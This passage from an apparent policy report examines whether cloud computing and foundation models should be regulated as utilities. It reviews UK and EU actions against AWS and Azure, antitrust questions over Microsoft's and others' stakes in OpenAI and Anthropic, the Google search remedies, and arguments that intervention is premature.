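Opponents of utility treatment point out that cloud services vary far more than water does. Each large provider sells hundreds of products, which differ in design as well as price. Nie and colleagues answer that computing power is easy to meter. That is true of the simplest services, such as storing a gigabyte for a month, but a database with unique features has no obvious standard unit. A regulator could regulate only the simple services, but providers would then have a reason to move their profits into the others.

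Falling costs also make cloud prices hard to regulate. Water pipes last for decades, but in 2025 Amazon shortened the working life it assumes for some servers from six years to five because AI was changing quickly. If a chip costs $30,000, a regulator that spreads the cost over six years allows $5,000 a year for it, and one that spreads it over three allows $10,000. Much of the regulated price would depend on a guess about when the chip will become obsolete. Britain faced a milder form of this problem when it privatised British Telecom in 1984 and capped annual price rises at inflation minus a fixed percentage. The cap gave the company a reason to cut costs, but the regulator still had to predict how fast they would fall.

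Amazon says it has lowered its prices more than a hundred times since AWS opened in 2006. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardware prices have also fallen throughout that period, and a company can cut its prices while keeping part of the saving. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also argues that more than 85% of the world's spending on information technology still goes to computers on customers' own premises, which would make AWS a modest part of a huge market. Amazon has an obvious interest in defining the market this widely. The definition is more appropriate for a bank deciding whether to keep its old servers than for a start-up that needs ten thousand AI chips next month.

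New companies have still entered the cloud market. CoreWeave, which began in 2017 by mining cryptocurrency, became a large supplier of AI computing and listed on the stock market in March 2025. Its rise counts against the claim that the cloud is a natural monopoly. However, Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024, so CoreWeave was partly selling capacity to a company it might otherwise have competed with.

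The existing providers are also still investing heavily, with Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, together spending more than $250 billion on capital projects in 2025. Defenders of the industry see this as evidence of competition and fear that price caps would discourage investment. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) treats the same spending as a sign of entrenchment, since the two companies' investment appears to have far outpaced their competitors'. Price caps set by the usual utility method might instead encourage too much investment, as Averch and Johnson predicted, and customers would pay for unneeded data centres.

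On balance, the cloud looks like an oligopoly whose customers struggle to switch providers. That supports rules on switching, published prices and resilience, and makes a reasonable case for separation, but a much weaker one for price control. The institute's plan to use utility law also contains a tension, because traditional utility law often protects a single supplier from competition, while the institute wants more suppliers.

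### Are foundation models closer to natural monopoly?

Foundation models fit the cost test better than the cloud does, because so much of the money is spent before they serve any customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Fixed costs were therefore about two and a half times variable costs, whereas in the water example they are equal.

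The market still has only a few leading suppliers, as Vipra and Korinek expected. But a regulator looking for the natural monopolist in 2023 would have chosen OpenAI, and by 2025 Anthropic had overtaken it in sales of model access. The International Center for Law & Economics, which takes money from companies with interests in such disputes, has cited OpenAI's rise to argue that incumbents with far more data don't always win.

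The cost test misleads here partly because a model loses its commercial value much faster than a water network. Its developer has to pay most of the fixed cost again for the next generation, and each generation gives competitors another chance. Models also differ, so customers may pay for two, though they would never pay for two water pipes. Some developers also release their models for anyone to download. Many companies can then compete to offer a good open model at a price close to the cost of the computing, and the cost of developing a model no longer keeps them out.

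This could change if training costs grew until only one company could afford to train the best model, or if developers stopped releasing open models. A price cap before then would be a mistake, because a regulator would have to guess how long a model will stay useful and which failed experiments customers should pay for.

### What Britain and the European Union have done

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its cloud inquiry in October 2023, a month before the institute's report. The inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Cloud “remains central” to CMA’s approach* recounts. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) ended on 31 July 2025 with a recommendation that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status" in the cloud, which would let it impose rules of conduct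 on each.

On 31 March 2026 the authority declined to open those cases and instead accepted promises from both companies to reduce their fees for moving data out and to make their systems work together better. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes the promises as non-binding. By October the authority had concluded that the companies could do more, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about tools that control who may use a system and about Kubernetes, which helps software run on different clouds.

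The CMA has gone further with Microsoft's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) of 16 October would give Microsoft strategic market status in that market, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. The case bears on the cloud because Microsoft can charge customers more to run its software on a competitor's cloud than on Azure. A conduct rule would forbid this practice but leave Microsoft's incentive for it, which selling off Azure would remove.

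The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes binding duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, normally when a service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Those thresholds suit app stores and social networks better than the cloud, where one customer may be a bank with millions of customers of its own. The Commission can also designate a service after an investigation, and it opened investigations of AWS and Azure in November 2025. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both were important gateways between businesses and their customers, even though they did not meet the thresholds. It cited high switching costs and found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud.

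On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated both services, making them the first cloud services covered by the act. They have six months to comply (Novinky.cz, *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla*, 2026). According to El Folio, Amazon said it would appeal, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud. The Commission's main concerns include obstacles to switching clouds and to using different clouds together.

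The designation doesn't set prices or make either company sell its cloud. From 12 January 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, will ban charges for switching providers, a rule more like telephone number portability than a water company's price cap. The Commission is also conducting a third investigation, into whether the Digital Markets Act's existing duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud. The Open Markets Institute thinks they can't yet, and wants the EU to amend that act and add a formal duty of fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access.

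## Antitrust law: deals, data and control of AI developers

### Monopoly, mergers and minority stakes

In American antitrust law, Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolisation. The government has to prove that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by shutting out competitors, because winning a monopoly with a better product is lawful. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company from acquiring shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" lets the government act before any harm has happened.

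Section 7 also covers minority stakes. Between 1917 and 1919 the chemical company du Pont bought 23% of General Motors, and went on to supply about two-thirds of the carmaker's paint. The government sued in 1949. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the shares had given du Pont an unlawful advantage over other suppliers, and it later made du Pont sell them. The case is the closest precedent for the AI deals that worry the Open Markets Institute, in which a supplier of computing power owns part of a large customer. It also shows that American courts can undo a deal decades later.

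Enforcers rarely wait that long. A 1976 law requires companies to report large deals in advance, but an investor in a partnership or limited liability company normally has to report only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits or assets. OpenAI's commercial arm was a limited liability company in 2023, and press reports put Microsoft's interest in it at up to 49%. An unreported deal can still be unlawful, but the agency then has to find and undo it after the companies have begun working together.

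European merger laws depend more on control. In the institute's 2024 report with Mozilla, Max von Thun and Daniel Hanley explain that the European Commission must find "decisive influence", which usually means half the votes or a veto over major decisions. Britain requires only "material influence". Regulators there generally presume it at 25% of the shares but can review smaller stakes, as they did when Amazon bought 16% of the delivery company Deliveroo. Size thresholds exclude other deals. The institute notes that Germany's competition authority thought Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI as early as 2019, but could not review the partnership because OpenAI did little business in Germany until 2023.

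A large company can also hire a developer's staff without buying its shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the employees of Inflection AI, and reportedly paid the start-up about $650 million. The European Commission decided that this was a merger but fell below the thresholds for review.

Paying in computing gives a cloud provider an advantage over other investors. Suppose a provider gives a start-up $100 million of computing in return for shares, and supplying it costs the provider $60 million. The provider has bought $100 million of shares for $60 million, while a pension fund would have to pay the full price. The start-up gets something it needed anyway, and builds its software around the provider's tools. A provider might want such a deal without any plan to exclude competitors, so harmful deals are hard to identify.

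### What the institute would change

The 2023 report called for reversing gatekeepers' AI deals and blocking new ones. Von Thun and Hanley turned this into specific changes that a legislature could adopt. The EU could lower its threshold for merger review from "decisive" to "material" influence, perhaps only in certain sectors. When reviewing mergers, authorities could consider large transfers of data, mass hiring, and terms that make a developer use its investor's technology. They could also review a buyer's small acquisitions together, as Australia planned to do.

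Where merger law doesn't reach a partnership, the Open Markets Institute would have regulators use the laws against anticompetitive agreements, which apply even without a change of control. It would also rather regulators block a deal or order a sale than accept promises of good behaviour, such as keeping two sets of data apart, because regulators struggle to monitor promises in a fast-moving market.

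The Open Markets Institute's main fear was that partners would stop competing with each other. It expected OpenAI to avoid challenging Microsoft, and Microsoft to be reluctant to build its own advanced models after investing billions in OpenAI's.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, which brought its total investment to about $13 billion. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the terms. OpenAI had to run its models and services on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and buy supercomputers that Microsoft built for it. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and OpenAI chose which models to develop.

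In December 2023, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, the British authority opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had grown into control. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence but not control, partly because OpenAI had just gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. The authority therefore had no merger to review, but it said it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. It could no longer examine how Microsoft first gained its influence in 2019, when it had seen no reason to investigate because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain.

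In the United States, the FTC's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It expressly makes no judgement about whether anyone broke the law. According to the FTC's summary, the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and all three investors also develop their own models. Lina Khan said such deals could create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information.

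Microsoft and OpenAI have since rewritten much of the agreement. The table compares the 2023 terms with those that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 and Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026.

| | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft only, apart from waivers | Other suppliers allowed; OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of Azure | Microsoft remains the "primary" cloud partner |
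| Access to OpenAI's models through an API | Azure only | Azure only, with an exception for national security customers | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, apart from OpenAI's own rights | Exclusive until artificial general intelligence | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Both companies pay | Both companies pay | Only OpenAI pays, to 2030 and up to a cap |

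OpenAI now buys computing from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft. It expanded a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services by $100 billion over eight years, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. By July 2026 Amazon had also completed a $50 billion investment for about 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft still recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026).

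The fear that Microsoft and OpenAI would stop competing now looks too pessimistic. By June 2025 OpenAI was reportedly offering discounts on ChatGPT that took business customers from Microsoft. A year later Microsoft had its own advanced models, which Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, describes as direct competition for OpenAI. But Microsoft was not free to pursue artificial general intelligence independently until the October 2025 agreement, so the earlier contract had restricted competition much as von Thun and Hanley suspected. Regulators' attention may have encouraged the companies to loosen their terms, and OpenAI's need for more computing power than Microsoft could supply probably did too.

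Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring, still weakens its incentive to compete with OpenAI. If Microsoft wins a customer from OpenAI and gains $100 of profit that OpenAI loses, Microsoft's share of that loss is $27, so it is only $73 better off. It would still want the customer, but would offer a smaller discount to win one. Now that most of the exclusive terms have gone, a Section 7 challenge would probably have to rest on effects like this.

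### Anthropic's investors

Google and Amazon, which compete as cloud providers, had together invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by 2024. Amazon became Anthropic's "primary" cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips. Anthropic could also buy computing from Google, which gave it a stronger bargaining position than OpenAI had in 2023. Britain's competition authority ended its inquiries into both investments in 2024. It ended the Amazon inquiry because Anthropic's turnover was too small, and the Google inquiry because it found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic.

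Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, but their interests differ somewhat. Google's Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's Claude, while Amazon has mostly earned money from AI by renting out computers and selling access to other companies' models. In November 2025 Microsoft also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

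All three of the largest cloud providers have backed Anthropic, and two of them have also backed OpenAI. Merger law treats each stake separately, and none of them gives control. Through these stakes combined, the leading independent developers share owners who are also their suppliers and often their competitors. Von Thun and Hanley suggest reviewing each buyer's small purchases together, but this would catch only part of the problem because the overlap involves several buyers.

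### Platform data as public data

One argument for the Open Markets Institute's proposal to treat platform data as public in nature is that data can protect a leading AI company from competitors. According to the 2024 report, people's conversations with a popular chatbot show its developer which answers work. The developer uses them to improve the chatbot, which attracts more users and produces more data. Companies that own search engines or social networks also start with data that nobody else can collect.

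"Public in nature" can't sensibly mean that anyone may read the data. A city could use a map service's records to count the cars that cross a bridge, but the same records could also show that one driver visits a cancer clinic every week. A workable law would release the first kind of information and keep the second private. It might also bar the platform from using its own records for some purposes, such as training a model, which would narrow its advantage without giving private information to more companies.

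Antitrust law has made monopolists share knowledge before. In 1956 AT&T settled a government case by agreeing to license its existing patents, nearly all of them free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the settlement increased innovation, but mainly outside telecommunications equipment, a market where AT&T could still keep competitors out. Making a platform share its data might likewise do little for innovation in its own market if it kept control of distribution. Patents are also easier to share than personal data, because they are already published and describe inventions rather than people.

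The institute's proposal goes further than this precedent, because AT&T's duty to license came from a settlement with one company accused of breaking the law. American courts otherwise seldom order a company to help its competitors. A duty covering every essential platform would almost certainly need new legislation.

### The Google search order

The nearest modern equivalent is the government's case against Google's search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default. Default status also brought Google data, so it could learn from rare searches that Microsoft's Bing never received. The court cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct search phrases, of which 93% appeared only on Google and under 5% only on Bing.

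The Justice Department first asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI developers, a remedy meant to help independent developers. Anthropic, which could have lost a major investor, objected that a forced sale would harm it. In March 2025 the department dropped the request and asked only for advance notice of new AI investments.

In September 2025, Mehta let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use search results, but not its advertising data. The remedies last six years. In December, he limited contracts that make Google's search engine or AI app the default to one year.

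Mehta saw generative AI chatbots as new competition for search, which was a reason for restraint in his decision. He remarked that predicting the future was not a judge's forte. But the ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's Gemini app, to stop Google from repeating in AI what it had done in search. Chatbot developers may also qualify for the data. An OpenAI executive had testified that Google turned down OpenAI's request for access to search results.

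Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and most of the states that had sued with it also appealed in February, putting the remedies before the federal appeals court in Washington.

The order is much narrower than a public-data regime. It followed nearly five years of litigation over proven misconduct, and it gives data to competitors without a public body deciding which uses serve the public.

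### Is it too early to intervene?

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares antitrust action in generative AI to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Barnett considers partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI an efficient division of labour, because Microsoft had money and computers, OpenAI had researchers, and ordinary investors might have found the cost and risk too great.

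Barnett also doubts that a company gains much by extending a monopoly from one layer of the stack to the next. Suppose people will pay $20 a month for a chatbot that costs its developer $8 to provide, excluding cloud services. A monopoly cloud provider with costs of $5 can charge the developer the remaining $12 and make $7. If it takes over the chatbot, it collects $20, pays $13 in costs and still makes $7. A takeover would then make sense only if it cut costs or improved the product.

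Barnett accepts an exception where a company uses its position to exclude an equally efficient competitor. In the 1990s Microsoft restricted the distribution of Netscape's browser, a product that might have made Windows less important. A model developer can threaten a cloud provider in a similar way, by building its own data centres or taking its customers to another cloud. OpenAI has since done both to some extent, after Microsoft relaxed the exclusive terms that had restricted it.

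Barnett's argument is weakest on those terms. The article, which covers events to the end of 2025, says that OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was not exclusive and that OpenAI could license its technology to Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI could supply ChatGPT to Apple, but Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to API sales. Barnett's description became broadly accurate in April 2026, a month after the article appeared.

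Barnett asks critics to show how else OpenAI could have raised the money. That challenge is fair for 2019, when few investors would have taken the risk, but it is less persuasive now that Amazon has invested $50 billion without getting the exclusive rights Microsoft once had. A rule against exclusive terms would still let companies invest, so it would be much less likely than a ban on investments to leave developers short of money.

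The International Center for Law & Economics bases its argument about data on OpenAI's rise against companies that had far more of it. More data of the same kind also tends to bring smaller and smaller gains, and one company's use of a fact doesn't stop others from using it. This is good evidence that a newcomer could enter the market without a platform's private data. But data from hundreds of millions of users may still be valuable to the company that holds it, and the Google case suggests that such data can matter a great deal in search.

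Von Thun replies to such objections that governments that wait "risk locking in monopolistic control" for decades, according to the Open Markets Institute's announcement of the 2024 report. Facebook's purchase of Instagram shows how waiting can defeat a case. The FTC let the deal through in 2012, then sued to undo it in 2020. A judge ruled against the agency in November 2025 because, given competition from TikTok and YouTube, it had not proved that Meta (formerly Facebook) still had a monopoly. Barnett could cite the same ruling as proof that markets correct themselves. Neither interpretation establishes what would have happened if Instagram had stayed independent.

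### Competition between models and control of computing

So far the market for models has not closed to competition in the way the institute feared. According to the OECD, which still calls the market highly oligopolistic, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price point rose from two to eight in three years. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced a new leader in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, but by November the firm ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

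Downloadable models also compete with closed models, which customers can reach only through their developers or approved sellers. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are among the American companies using Chinese downloadable models, which are cheap and easy to customise, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). But closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to research cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*.

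These facts support Barnett on models, where a merger authority would struggle to say which developer needed protection from which. They don't show that the market for the computing power those models run on is competitive. Most of the leading developers either belong to a large cloud provider or rent from one, and when OpenAI moved away from Microsoft, it took much of its business to Amazon. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud owners are best placed to profit from AI because demand for models creates demand for their computers. Cheaper models could even strengthen cloud owners, because if several developers offer similar models at low prices, customers can switch easily, and more of the profit may go to whoever owns the scarce chips and data centres.

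The antitrust case against contracts that tie a developer to one cloud is stronger than the case against every investment a cloud company makes. Banning such contracts would protect competition regardless of which developer leads. Downloadable models also help competition, since a customer can move one to another cloud or run it on its own machines. But the House committee chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure for security reasons. That would leave contractors and infrastructure operators with fewer alternatives unless American developers released comparable models.
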